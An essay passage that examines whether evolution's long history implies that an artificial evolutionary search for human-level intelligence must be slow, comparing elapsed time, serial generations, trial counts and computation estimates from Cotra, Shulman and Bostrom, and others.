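# Whether the slowness of natural evolution limits the artificial search for intelligence

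## What the speed of evolution could mean

Life on Earth is at least 3.5 billion years old, and for nearly all of that time no organism could plan, argue or use language as people do. Brains with those abilities arose through natural selection, the process by which heritable traits that help organisms leave more offspring become more common in a population. Since the 1950s, programmers have imitated this process with evolutionary algorithms, computer searches that vary candidate solutions, score them, and build the next generation from the better ones. Some researchers hope that this or another kind of automated search could produce a machine as intelligent as a person. A common objection is that evolution took billions of years to produce intelligence, so an artificial search for it must be extremely slow, if it can succeed at all.

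*Can Computers Evolve to Program Themselves Without Programmers?* (2020) makes a version of the objection, saying that evolutionary computation assumes computer speed will "make up for the lack of billions of years of evolution". It was published by Mind Matters, an outlet of the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design. Other writers draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) traces the optimistic view to the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers. Moravec and Chalmers argue that if a blind process produced intelligence, engineers who can plan ahead should be able to produce it too, probably within this century. Moravec compared this with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

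### Variation, selection and inheritance

Natural selection occurs when individuals in a population differ from one another, some of the differences affect how many offspring they leave, and offspring inherit those differences. For example, in a colony of bacteria exposed to an antibiotic, a few cells may carry a mutation that helps them survive. They divide while the others die, and their descendants inherit the mutation, so resistant cells eventually fill the dish. Even a trait this valuable can take hundreds of generations to predominate in the laboratory, according to *Moravec’s paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024).

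An evolutionary algorithm copies this loop. The following toy version looks for a string of twenty ones:

1. Write down 100 random strings of twenty zeros and ones.
2. Score each string by counting its ones.
3. Keep the 50 best strings and delete the rest.
4. Copy each survivor once, giving every digit in the copy a 1-in-20 chance of flipping.
5. Go back to line 2, and stop when some string scores 20.

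Line 4 provides inheritance and variation, and lines 2 and 3 provide selection. There are 1,048,576 possible strings, so random guessing would take about a million tries on average. The loop usually finds the right string within a few dozen generations, or a couple of thousand tries, because each generation starts from strings that are already partly right.

Scoring one string in line 2 is a fitness evaluation, meaning one trial that determines one candidate's score. It takes almost no computation. For an organism, the trial is its whole life, and the score is the number of descendants it leaves. Unlike the toy program, whose target the programmer chose, natural selection has no target. Scoring typically takes more computation than any other part of an evolutionary algorithm, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, and a search for artificial minds would plausibly have to simulate brain development,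 learning and cognition just to score one candidate.

### Where to start the clock

The Earth formed about 4.5 billion years ago, and life followed by 3.5 billion years ago at the latest. Nervous systems came much later. The date that recurs in this debate comes from Ajeya Cotra, who in 2020 wrote a long draft report that forecast AI progress from biological comparisons. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her reasoning: almost all animals have neurons, so the first neurons probably appeared around the time that animals split from other complex-celled life, which an online database of such splits puts at about 600 million years ago. (Her headline forecast, which centred on the 2050s for human-level AI, no longer seems plausible according to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026), but her figures for evolution do not depend on it.)

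The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. The human lineage split from that of crows about 300 million years ago, from that of elephants about 100 million years ago, and from that of chimpanzees only six or seven million years ago. Specifically human evolution therefore takes up about one per cent of the time since the first neurons.

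Most writers who compare AI with evolution count only from the first neurons, ignoring the three billion years before them, because engineers don't have to repeat what evolution achieved in that time. Computers run on electricity, so their builders don't have to reinvent the molecules that supply cells with energy, although that kind of molecular evolution may account for a large part of all the selection on Earth. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argued in 2008 that people could therefore retrace evolution's progress in far less time and with fewer resources. In a 2004 book, however, the computer scientist Eric Baum argued that some developments before neurons do matter for AI, because the way a genome is organised is a valuable representation for an evolutionary search to work on.

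Starting from the first cells instead of the first neurons makes the evolutionary history about six times longer, but it increases the number of organisms, and so the size of the search, far more. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate of 4 to 6 × 10^30 prokaryotes (bacteria and other cells without a nucleus) alive today, while nematodes, the tiny worms that Cotra takes as her typical animal, number perhaps 10^20 to 10^22. Counting organisms without neurons therefore increases the total by a factor of roughly a billion.

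### Five quantities under one word

"Slow" can refer to at least five different things here, and writers often slide from one to another without noticing.

The simplest measure of evolution's speed is elapsed time, such as the years between the first neurons and the first humans, or the hours between starting a program and reading its result.

Evolution's serial depth is the number of generations that must happen one after another, however much hardware runs in parallel, because a parent must be born before its child. Over 600 million years, animals that breed once a year produce 600 million successive generations, and animals that breed every week produce about 31 billion. Three hundred generations take about a week for bacteria that divide every half hour, and 7,500 years for people who have children at 25.

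Another measure is the number of trials, or fitness evaluations, which is roughly the number of individuals that have ever lived. Baum very roughly estimated that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. The lower figure must be too low, since more than 10^30 prokaryotes are alive now.

A search's total computation is the number of trials multiplied by the computation each requires. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point arithmetic operations. Neurons do not do floating-point arithmetic, so a FLOP figure for evolution is the number of operations a computer would need to do the same work. Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons by the computation that all nervous systems together perform in a second, and arrived at about 10^41 FLOP, which the literature calls the evolution anchor. Elapsed time is only one of the factors in her formula. Epoch AI, a research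 organisation, describes the anchor as treating evolution as a very big search that eventually stumbled on the human brain. Cotra's report also considers a much smaller benchmark, the computation in one person's brain from birth to the age of 32.

The last quantity is the information gained by selection, meaning how much information about what works has accumulated in the surviving genomes. This can be small even when the other quantities are enormous. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which hold 750 megabytes at two bits each (Erdil gives 400). Everything that selection added to the human line and did not lose again has to fit in that space, except for anything a fertilised egg passes on outside the genome. A neural network with one adjustable number for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses would take up about 100 terabytes, more than a hundred thousand times as much.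 Erdil concludes that selection cannot have set the brain's connections one by one and can only have shaped how a brain grows and learns.

A small calculation shows how these quantities can differ. Suppose two evolutionary algorithms run on a million processors, each of which can do one trial per second, and each trial takes a million FLOP. The wide search has a population of a million and runs for 100 generations. The narrow search has a population of 100 and runs for a million generations. In both, the best candidate becomes the parent of the whole next generation. Selecting one of N candidates can add at most log₂ N bits of information per generation.

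| | Wide search | Narrow search |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 100 million | 100 million |
| Computation | 10^14 FLOP | 10^14 FLOP |
| Sequential generations | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Elapsed time | 100 seconds | about 11.6 days |
| Most information selection could add | about 2,000 bits | about 6.6 million bits |

The two searches try the same number of candidates and do the same amount of arithmetic, but the narrow one takes ten thousand times as long because it uses only 100 of its processors. It could also accumulate over three thousand times as much information. Processors a thousand times faster would cut both elapsed times by a factor of a thousand and change no other row. Simulating a larger brain for every candidate would increase the computation but not the number of trials. The 11.6 days that the narrow search took are not enough to work out any of its other figures, and the 600 million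 years that brains took to evolve are not enough to work out the same figures for evolution.

Even within biology, the time a skill has had to evolve is a doubtful measure of its difficulty. Moravec relied on this measure in a 1988 book that tried to explain why intelligence tests and draughts were easier for machines than seeing and walking. He wrote that perception and movement draw on a billion years of experience encoded in the brain, while abstract thought is "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old". On this view, the oldest skills should be the hardest to reproduce. Erdil partly agrees, but argues that a skill's age matters only if selection for it was also strong. Basic communication is ancient, yet selection did little to improve it before humans, because an animal gains little from communicating well among others that do it badly.

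Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, rejects the inference more thoroughly. He argues that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks, and that reasoning may not be separable from the older abilities underneath it. He also points to vision, once a standard example of a skill thought to be hard for computers because it evolved long ago. Computer vision improved sharply around 2012, after researchers began training neural networks on graphics processors. One skill can't refute a claim about skills in general, but in this case half a billion years of selection for eyesight was a poor guide to how long engineers would need.

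### Two arguments from evolution

Shulman and Bostrom separated two arguments that earlier optimists had tended to run together. They call one the argument from problem difficulty. It has four premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. If the task is non-hard for evolutionary processes, then building a machine with human-level intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
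4. If building one is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before too long.

Intelligence is "non-hard" to evolve if a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, so that most planets with life also end up with intelligence. If that is the case, it follows that engineers will build human-level machine intelligence before long. In the contrasting scenario, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10^1000 planets with life evolves one.

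Shulman and Bostrom regard the first premise as well established and are willing to grant the last. The argument depends mainly on the two middle premises. The fact that human intelligence evolved here does not by itself show that it was non-hard to evolve, because observers can only find themselves on a planet where such intelligence evolved. The step from evolution to engineers requires some confidence that people are good at finding clever solutions, and the evidence for that has to come from somewhere other than evolution. But if engineers can solve even problems that would defeat blind evolution, then evolution's success no longer contributes anything to the argument.

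These four premises do not require anyone to repeat what evolution did, just as building aeroplanes did not require breeding birds. Evolution's slowness can still count against the argument, but only as a hint that the problem is hard. A critic who uses it that way has to explain why a problem that took natural selection a long time should also take engineers a long time.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms also rests on the premises that evolution produced human intelligence and that doing so was non-hard. It replaces the general claim about engineers with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to run genetic algorithms (a common type of evolutionary algorithm) that match, on a human timescale, all the "cumulative optimization power" that natural selection exerted in our ancestry. The conclusion is that such algorithms will then produce results comparable to some of evolution's,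 including human-level intelligence.

This argument does require repeating evolution's search, or running one of equal power, so the slowness of evolution bears on it directly. "On a human timescale" fixes the elapsed time, but "optimization power" could refer to generations, trials, computation or information, and the premise might be true for one of these and false for another. Shulman and Bostrom test it for computation and find that a straightforward rerun of evolution would stay out of reach even after another century of growth in computing power at the historical rate. The argument then depends on how much more efficient than natural selection an artificial search could be, which they do not try to estimate.

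Cotra's evolution anchor falls somewhere between the two arguments. It assumes, in words Sempere quotes, that human designs and training methods will be "about as efficient as natural selection", but it does not require anyone to rerun evolution. On that assumption, an engineer could use a quite different method and still need about as much computation as evolution did.

These arguments have led to four positions on evolution's slowness, and a writer can hold more than one. Some say that the hundreds of millions of years are irrelevant to artificial search, because a simulation need not run in real time. Others reply that the duration reflects an amount of computation, which a simulation would still have to perform. The roboticist Alan Winfield raised the same worry when he asked how much energy artificial evolution would need even if we had the right algorithm. A third group holds that natural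 selection is so wasteful a search that neither its duration nor its computation is a guide to what engineers will need. Others suspect that intelligence evolved unusually quickly on Earth by luck, in which case such a search would usually take far longer than 600 million years.

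## The case that elapsed time does not matter

Those who consider evolution's hundreds of millions of years irrelevant argue that simulated time, which passes inside a model, need not match real time, which passes for the person watching it. A computer simulation of a falling stone can finish before a real stone would have landed, or it can run for a week. Natural selection could go only as fast as animals hatched, grew and bred, but a program can simulate a creature's whole life in a fraction of a second.

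### From Turing to Tierra

Turing (1950) compared evolution with the making of a thinking machine. He proposed writing a program that resembled a child's mind and teaching it, instead of programming an adult mind directly. He did not expect the first child machine to be a good one, so an experimenter would build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. The child machine's structure corresponds to the hereditary material, changes to the machine correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement replaces natural selection.

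Turing hoped that an experimenter's search for an intelligent machine would be quicker than evolution, because "the survival of the fittest is a slow method for measuring advantages". An experimenter could use intelligence to speed up the process, and could also trace a weakness to its cause and think of a change that would probably cure it, instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. Turing expected to save time by making fewer and better-chosen trials, not by using faster machines. He thought the machines of 1950 were probably fast enough already, since their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

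Lawrence Fogel and two colleagues at the aerospace company General Dynamics described the "fast-time evolution" of finite-state machines in *Intelligent decision-making through a simulation of evolution* (Fogel, Owens and Walsh, 1965). A finite-state machine has a fixed set of internal states, and its next state and output depend only on its present state and the latest input. Their program made a mutated copy of a machine, ran parent and offspring over the recorded history of their environment, and kept whichever scored higher. It repeated this many times, and when a real-world decision was due, it used the surviving machine to make it.

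They tested the method on an IBM 7094 mainframe. In one experiment, the evolving machines had to predict the output of another machine, which was driven by random noise and produced one of four symbols at each step. After 160 predictions they were right 51.5 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. When the program also received the noise as input, the score rose to 80 per cent. The summary of a follow-up article, *Intelligent decision making through a simulation of evolution* (Fogel, Owens and Walsh, 1966), begins "A computer replaces the Galapagos Islands".

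Hans Moravec expected robots to pass through roughly the same stages as animals, but at a pace that depended on computer power. In *The Universal Robot*, he likened factory machinery without computers to single-celled organisms, and the best computer-controlled robots of the early 1990s to the simpler invertebrates. He thought a thousandfold increase in computer power over the following decade would make reptile-like senses and movement possible. Natural selection took about 300 million years to get from the first neurons to the reptile-like ancestor of people and crows.

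Moravec had argued since the 1970s that processing power was important, but not everyone in AI agreed. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) is a note from a computer file with the initials JMC, presumably those of the AI pioneer John McCarthy. Its writer saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power then available, which was a thousand times what Moravec considered necessary.

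Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses evolution to support his first premise, that human-level AI will exist before long (within centuries). He thinks people should in principle be able to produce intelligence much faster than evolution did, "by using our intelligence", which is close to Turing's reason. He also lists objections to the argument, including that evolution may have needed an enormously complex history that nobody could ever duplicate artificially.

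The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky took up that objection. Chalmers answers in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that the argument does not require anyone to emulate the whole history of evolution. It requires only a relevantly similar process, one that also produces an intelligent system, and this process may take a quite different route. He concedes that he has no conclusive argument against the possibility that intelligence needs more complexity than people could replicate within centuries, though he would be surprised if it did. He gives the evolutionary argument a secondary role, behind an argument from simulating a human brain.

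In his 1994 book *Out of Control*, the journalist Kevin Kelly recounts asking the biologist Tom Ray where artificial evolution would find the time that natural evolution had needed. Ray had written Tierra, a program in which short pieces of computer code copy themselves, mutate and compete. He answered that "in evolution, a generation sets the time scale". A generation lasts about thirty years for people and a fraction of a second for his creatures, and he could also turn up the mutation rate. Ray admitted that the question worried him too, and he wasn't sure of his answer.

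### The argument in steps

Ray's answer can be written as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection produced human intelligence through a long series of generations, in each of which some variants left more offspring than others.
2. The number of years this took depended on how long each generation lasted.
3. A computer can run a generation of simulated creatures in far less time than a generation of animals takes.
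4. Therefore an artificial search could go through as many generations as natural selection did in far fewer years.

The argument defeats one inference, that because evolution took hundreds of millions of years, an artificial search must take about as long. Biology alone gives good grounds to reject it, since bacteria can go through as many generations in a week as people do in thousands of years.

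Turing and Chalmers also claim that an intelligent designer needs fewer trials than natural selection did. This claim and the one about computer speed are independent. A fast computer would get through the generations sooner even if designers were no better than blind mutation, and a clever designer would need fewer trials even if each one had to happen in real time.

Simulated time can also run slower than real time. Chalmers notes that AI systems in a virtual world can be no faster than the computer that runs it, and that if they had undesirable properties, people could slow the world down instead of switching it off. Whether Premise 3 holds therefore depends on the machine and the simulated creatures, and it becomes harder to satisfy as the creatures and their surroundings become more complex.

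Speed also does not help a search that has no gradual path to follow. In *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962), the mathematician Hans Bremermann argued that physics limits a gram of matter to processing about 2 × 10^47 bits per second. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running for ten billion years, would therefore process fewer than 10^93 bits. Bremermann compared limits of this kind with the number of possible move sequences in chess, which is about 10^120. He concluded that the speed of future supercomputers would not be enough to solve problems whose possibilities multiply in this way. A rerun of evolution can work only if small improvements lead most of the way to intelligence, which is the "non-hard" premise of Shulman and Bostrom's arguments.

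### Simulated experience and the clock

Simulated experience can run faster than real time. *Without Miracles*, by Gary Cziko, describes computer models of evolution that people can watch from beginning to end in hours, minutes or even seconds. In the late 1980s the computer designer Daniel Hillis evolved programs that sort lists of numbers on his Connection Machine, which had 64,000 processors. Each candidate program had its own processor, so testing 64,000 of them took about as long as testing one. The population went through tens of thousands of generations, which would have taken tens of thousands of years for animals that breed once a year. Hillis presented the work as a way to solve practical optimisation problems, for which nobody could have waited that long.

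Game-playing systems later accumulated experience on a much larger scale. In 2018 OpenAI reported that OpenAI Five, its system for the team video game Dota 2, played 180 years' worth of games against itself every day. It learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts itself according to the rewards its actions bring. Although this is not evolution, it also let the system gain experience much faster than real time, at about 66,000 times the rate of a single team.

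Physics simulators have also sped up learning for robots. Rudin and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated thousands of four-legged robots at once on a single graphics processor. All the robots shared one controller, which learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in about twenty.

These speed-ups came mainly from running many copies side by side. OpenAI Five used about 128,000 processor cores, so the average core ran the game at only about half its normal speed. Running copies side by side works very well for testing many candidates from the same generation, but the next generation cannot be tested alongside them because it cannot begin until the program has selected its parents.

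### Generations that must wait for one another

Serial depth therefore sets a minimum running time that extra hardware cannot reduce. If a search needs G successive generations, each lifetime takes L steps, and each step takes s seconds, then

minimum time = G × L × s.

Suppose a search needs a billion generations, somewhat more than the 600 million that animals breeding once a year have gone through since neurons first appeared. If each lifetime has a million steps and each step takes a microsecond, a lifetime lasts one second and the search takes a billion seconds, or about 32 years. If a lifetime has only 10,000 steps, the search takes about four months. With enough processors, a larger population neither lengthens nor shortens these times.

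The result depends heavily on how much of a life the simulation includes. The table varies only this amount and keeps the billion generations and the microsecond steps fixed.

| Steps per lifetime | A life of that length | Minimum time for a billion generations |
|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 17 minutes at ten steps per second | about 4 months |
| 10^6 | 28 hours at ten steps per second | about 32 years |
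| 3 × 10^8 | one year at ten steps per second | about 10,000 years |
| 3 × 10^10 | one year at 1,000 steps per second | about a million years |

The last row comes closest to a faithful replay, because nerve cells fire and recover within milliseconds. Such a simulation would run a thousand times faster than real time but would still take longer than our species has existed.

It is also an assumption that each step takes a microsecond to compute. A processor can do thousands of simple operations in that time, but each step has to update a creature's brain, its body and whatever it is touching. If the brain is too large for one chip, signals have to travel between chips, and light covers only 300 metres in a microsecond. If each step took a tenth of the time, every figure in the table would be ten times smaller, but the totals for the long lives would still exceed a human lifetime.

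The same reasoning raises a problem for a calculation by Shulman and Bostrom. To estimate how powerful a computer would need to be to repeat evolution, they imagined simulating a billion years of nervous systems in one year. Each simulated second would have to take a billionth of a second. At a thousand steps per simulated second, each step would get a trillionth of a second, in which light travels a third of a millimetre. They were estimating the rate of computation, which does not depend on the order of the steps. But no computer could run that chain of lifetimes in a year at that level of detail, however many processors it had.

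There are several ways to speed up the search by reducing its serial depth. The most obvious is to shorten the organisms' lives. Shulman and Bostrom think it plausible that a test could measure an organism's competence with far fewer operations than its brain performs in a natural lifespan. For instance, a test may show within minutes whether a creature can find its way through a maze, and a program can skip the hours an animal spends asleep.

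Shulman and Bostrom also note, however, that an animal with a shorter expected life has less time to benefit from being good at learning. A search that cuts every life to a few minutes could end up favouring creatures with good reflexes. Short lives would also be a problem for Turing's child machines, since he assumed that teaching one would take about as much work as teaching a human child. Twenty years of childhood at ten steps per second comes to about 6.3 billion steps, which would take an hour and three-quarters at a microsecond per step. A billion such childhoods, one after another, would take about 200,000 years.

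But a search would not need long childhoods from the start. Seven million years of specifically human evolution, at 25 years per generation, contain about 280,000 generations. If only those generations had twenty-year childhoods, simulating the childhoods at 100,000 times real speed would take about 56 years. The worms, fish and early mammals before them could have much shorter tests.

Another way is to use fewer generations. Ray tried to do this with a higher mutation rate, but mutations also damage what selection has already built, which limits how far he could raise it. A larger population is a weak substitute for generations, because the information that selection can add per generation grows only with the logarithm of the population. Halving the number of generations therefore means squaring the population. A search with a thousand candidates per generation would need a million, and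 halving the generations again would take a trillion.

Turing's experimenter, who works out which change will fix a weakness, could save far more generations than either of these. How many depends on how wastefully natural selection searches, not on the computer's speed.

### When part of the search runs at its own pace

The calculations so far assume that everything in a trial runs inside the computer, but some trials depend on something outside it that will not speed up. *Without Miracles* describes the program that Richard Dawkins wrote for *The Blind Watchmaker*, in which the organisms are branching line drawings and the person at the screen picks which one will breed. The computer draws the next generation almost at once, then waits for the person to choose. If someone took five seconds over each choice and never slept, a billion generations would take nearly 160 years.

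A human teacher would slow down Turing's child machines. Fogel, Owens and Walsh avoided this problem by testing their machines on recorded history, which a computer can replay at its own speed. Their program still had to wait for the environment to produce new symbols, but it could run many generations in the meantime.

Physical robots are the plainest case in which elapsed time would limit the search. Someone who doubts that simulated worlds are realistic enough might want to evolve machines with real bodies, which would deal with real friction, light and weather. Shulman and Bostrom reject this in a footnote as prohibitively expensive and slow, and add that robots able to survive and reproduce in the wild would be very hard to build. They write that repeating important evolutionary developments with large robots interacting with the world in real time "might take millions of years".

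If each robot's trial lasts a day, 600 million successive generations take about 1.6 million years. With hour-long trials they take 68,000 years, and with minute-long trials more than a thousand. A factory with a million robots could test a million candidates in each generation, but the generations would take just as long. Faster processors would not help either, because a dropped cup takes the same time to reach the floor whatever computer controls the hand.

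These figures assume that every generation needs a real body. Most of the search could instead be done in simulation and the result transferred to hardware. Rudin and colleagues trained their walking controller on simulated robots and then moved it to a real one. The real world is then needed only for occasional checks. If a search of 600 million generations stopped for an hour-long trial on a real robot once every million generations, the 600 trials would take 25 days.

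Transfer works only if the simulation accurately reproduces whatever affects the behaviour. A search rewards whatever scores well, so if the simulated floor has slightly the wrong friction, the robots may come to depend on the error and fall over on a real floor. Walking is also a fairly modest test, because simulating it requires only bodies, ground and gravity. Behaviour that depends on other animals, soft materials or other people may need checking far more often than for an hour every million generations. The robots therefore show that premise 3 holds only for the parts of a trial that someone knows how to simulate, though this does not restore the original objection.

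### Natural, artificial and virtual evolution

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present his argument in New York in 2009 and later complained that, among other things, Chalmers had conflated natural selection, artificial selection, physical evolution and virtual evolution. Chalmers had proposed that, because evolution produced intelligence, simulated evolution in a virtual world would produce superintelligence. If these are different processes, success in one does not guarantee success in another.

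Pigliucci's four terms involve two separate distinctions. The first is whether organisms are physical, with bodies made of matter, or virtual, existing only as patterns in a computer. The second is who or what decides which of them reproduce. Wild animals and dogs are both physical, but wild animals undergo natural selection, while dogs undergo artificial selection because breeders choose the parents. Fogel's finite-state machines are virtual and under artificial selection, because the programmers set the goal that determined the score. Ray's Tierra is also virtual, but its selection is natural in the sense that no programmer scores the creatures, and those that copy themselves successfully become more common.

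The argument about elapsed time depends only on the step from physical to virtual evolution, which is the easier step to defend. A lineage passes through the same number of generations whether each lasts a year or a millisecond, and if the simulation reproduces what made some variants do better than others, selection will favour the same variants. Chalmers wrote that a relevantly similar process would be enough. He was replying to Plotnitsky, not Pigliucci, but his answer also applies here. The virtual process has to resemble evolution in the respects that produced intelligence, and elapsed time isn't obviously one of them.

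The step from natural to artificial selection is harder. *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms* points out that natural selection does not work towards a result specified in advance. Cheetahs are fast, but evolution did not set out to make a fast animal. They count as a success after the fact, and so would many other animals that might have evolved in their place. An engineer who wants a particular result has to specify it beforehand, and no other result will do. The paper offers this as part of the reason genetic algorithms perform less well than engineers might hope.

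Pigliucci's complaint is serious here. A programmer who leaves selection open, as Ray did, copies nature more closely but cannot be sure that intelligence will appear. One who scores candidates for intelligence has a target, but can no longer cite natural selection as proof that the method works, because natural selection never used such a score. Chalmers could answer that breeders have greatly changed animals by choosing which ones mate, and that a good score might lead to intelligence more directly than selection for survival did. That is a reasonable hope, but the evidence for it has to come from experiments with artificial selection, since the history of life on Earth contains no example of intelligence evolving that way.

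### From years to work

If elapsed time does not matter, the next question is how much computation all the simulated lives would take. Finney (1997), in a mailing list post titled *Re: Genius Dogs*, quotes another member's summary of a plan by the engineer Eric Drexler. Drexler proposed filling a simulated world with very simple creatures that must solve problems to get food, then letting them evolve for "a few hundred million SIMULATED years". To find out how many real years this would take, he calculated the computer power needed to simulate all the brains that had ever existed before humanity.

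The number of simulated years does not enter such a calculation directly. If the search needs W operations and the computer performs R operations per second, the run takes at least W/R seconds or the time its serial depth requires, whichever is longer. A billion one-second generations take 32 years. In that time, a computer that performs 10^18 FLOP per second, about what the largest scientific supercomputers of the mid-2020s can do, would get through 10^27 FLOP. If the search requires less computation than that, the need to run the generations in sequence determines how long it takes. If it requires Cotra's 10^41 FLOP, finishing in 32 years would take a computer a hundred trillion times as fast.

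## The case that computation is the real constraint

Running a simulation of evolution faster does not reduce the number of operations it requires. To finish a generation in an hour instead of a day, a programmer needs 24 times as many processors, or processors 24 times as fast.

People who regard computation as the real constraint accept that simulating 600 million years of evolution need not take 600 million years. But they argue that natural selection tested an enormous number of animals in that time, and that a search needing as many trials of equally complicated animals would have to do the computation for every trial. The total computation is the duration multiplied by the number of animals alive at once and by the amount of computation each nervous system did per second.

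Evolution's total computation is large mainly because there were so many animals. A single line of worm-like ancestors, with one alive at a time and each doing 10,000 operations a second, would have done about 2 × 10^20 FLOP in 600 million years, which a large AI data centre can now do in seconds. But selection needs competitors, and nearly all the computation took place in animals that were not our ancestors.

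### A billion years of neurons in one year

Shulman and Bostrom count neurons instead of animals, because a bee's brain costs far more to simulate than a gnat's.

Shulman and Bostrom start with insects, which dominate animal life on land. A honeybee has just under a million neurons, an ant about 250,000 and a fruit fly about 100,000, while most smaller insects may have only a few thousand. To err on the high side, they give each of the world's 10^19 insects as many neurons as a fruit fly, which makes 10^24. They then multiply by ten to cover birds, reptiles, mammals and the tiny crustaceans called copepods, and arrive at 10^25 neurons alive at any time. Before agriculture, humans had less than a ten-millionth of this total, since there were fewer than 10^7 of them, with fewer than 10^11 neurons each.

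Nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years. To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer has to simulate a billion seconds in every real second. If each of 10^25 neurons took one operation per simulated second, the computer would need to perform 10^25 × 10^9 = 10^34 FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

The last input, the computing power needed to simulate a neuron, is by far the least certain. A very simple model of a nerve cell takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces the electrical currents behind each nerve impulse, takes 1.2 million. Dividing the cell into many compartments and simulating each one adds another three or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A model that treats whole groups of neurons together could take two or three orders of magnitude less per neuron than the simple one. The table shows how much computing power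 the least and most demanding of these models would require.

| Model | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed to finish in a year | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 1 | 10^34 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^41 FLOP |
| Simple single neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^44 FLOP |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 million | 10^40 FLOP/s | 4 × 10^47 FLOP |
| Many compartments | 12 billion | 10^44 FLOP/s | 4 × 10^51 FLOP |

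The totals come from multiplying the speeds by the 32 million seconds in a year.

Shulman and Bostrom give the range of speeds as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The top of the range agrees with their inputs, but the bottom is a thousand times lower than their inputs imply. The copy on Bostrom's website, which has the journal's volume and page numbers, gives the same figure. The figure of 10^31 would be right only if each neuron took a thousandth of an operation per second, or one every 17 minutes. They may have subtracted the three orders of magnitude for grouped neurons twice, which would give 10^31, but this is only a guess because they don't show the multiplication.

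The correction strengthens their conclusion. They compared the range with Japan's K computer, then the fastest in the world at 10^16 FLOP/s, and noted that ordinary computers had recently been taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. They concluded that another century at that rate would not be enough. But a century would add almost fifteen orders of magnitude and bring the K computer's speed very close to 10^31 FLOP/s. Reaching 10^34 would take about 120 years, and reaching 10^44 would take nearly 190.

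The ten orders of magnitude between the top and bottom rows come entirely from uncertainty about how much of a neuron's activity matters. An engineer trying to evolve intelligence does not need to reproduce real nerve cells, so the lower estimates seem the fairer comparison for an artificial search. But they could be too low. If it takes a thousand simple units to do what one real neuron does, a search that uses simple units will need a thousand times as many of them, which would cancel most of the reduction in computation.

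### Cotra's evolution anchor

The best-known estimate comes from Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra wanted to know how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and she used six comparisons with biology to get a range of answers. The evolution anchor is the most expensive of the six. She calculates it as follows:

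10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP.

The first figure is the time since neurons appeared, 600 million years. That is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which Cotra rounds to 10^16. In the same passage she refers to about a billion years of evolutionary history, which would be 3.2 × 10^16 seconds. The difference is negligible compared with the uncertainty in the other two figures.

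The population of 10^21 is the middle of the estimated range for nematodes alive today, which Cotra took from a blog post on wild animal numbers. She assumes the average population over evolutionary history was about the same.

The third figure is how much computation one nematode does. *Caenorhabditis elegans*, an often-studied nematode, has about 7,500 synapses, the connections between neurons. Cotra allows 10,000 FLOP/s for the whole worm, or slightly more than one operation per synapse per second.

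Nematode worms account for most of Cotra's estimate of the computation it took to produce human intelligence. Cotra puts a human brain at about 10^15 FLOP/s, as much as a hundred billion nematodes. Seven billion people therefore do about 7 × 10^24 FLOP every second, nearly as much as the 10^25 of all the nematodes. But there have been billions of people only very recently. The ten million or fewer people who lived before agriculture would have done at most 10^22 FLOP per second, a thousandth of the nematodes' total, and for most of the past 600 million years there were no large brains at all. Animals with tiny nervous systems have probably been about as numerous as they are now throughout that time, so Cotra treats a nematode as the average ancestor.

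She does not count insects separately, although they could matter as much as the nematodes. Shulman and Bostrom's 10^19 insects would have 10^24 neurons in total if each had as many as a fruit fly. If each neuron had a hundred synapses and each synapse performed one operation per second, the insects would do 10^26 FLOP per second, ten times as much as the nematodes. If the average insect had only 3,000 neurons, the figure would drop to 3 × 10^24, less than a third of the nematodes' total. The choice of which animals to count can therefore shift the anchor by about a factor of ten.

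Cotra's total of 10^41 FLOP is close to the lowest total in the table above, 3 × 10^41. Both estimates put the computation done by all the nervous systems on Earth at 10^25 FLOP per second, and the totals differ only because they cover different lengths of time. But this agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the two estimates assume different numbers of neurons and different amounts of computation per neuron. *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, so the nematodes in Cotra's estimate have about 3 × 10^23 neurons in total, at about 33 FLOP/s each. Shulman and Bostrom assume over thirty times as many neurons, but their least demanding model uses only 1 FLOP/s for each. Combining Cotra's FLOP/s per neuron with Shulman and Bostrom's number of neurons would give a total of about 10^43 FLOP.

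### The weight Cotra gave it

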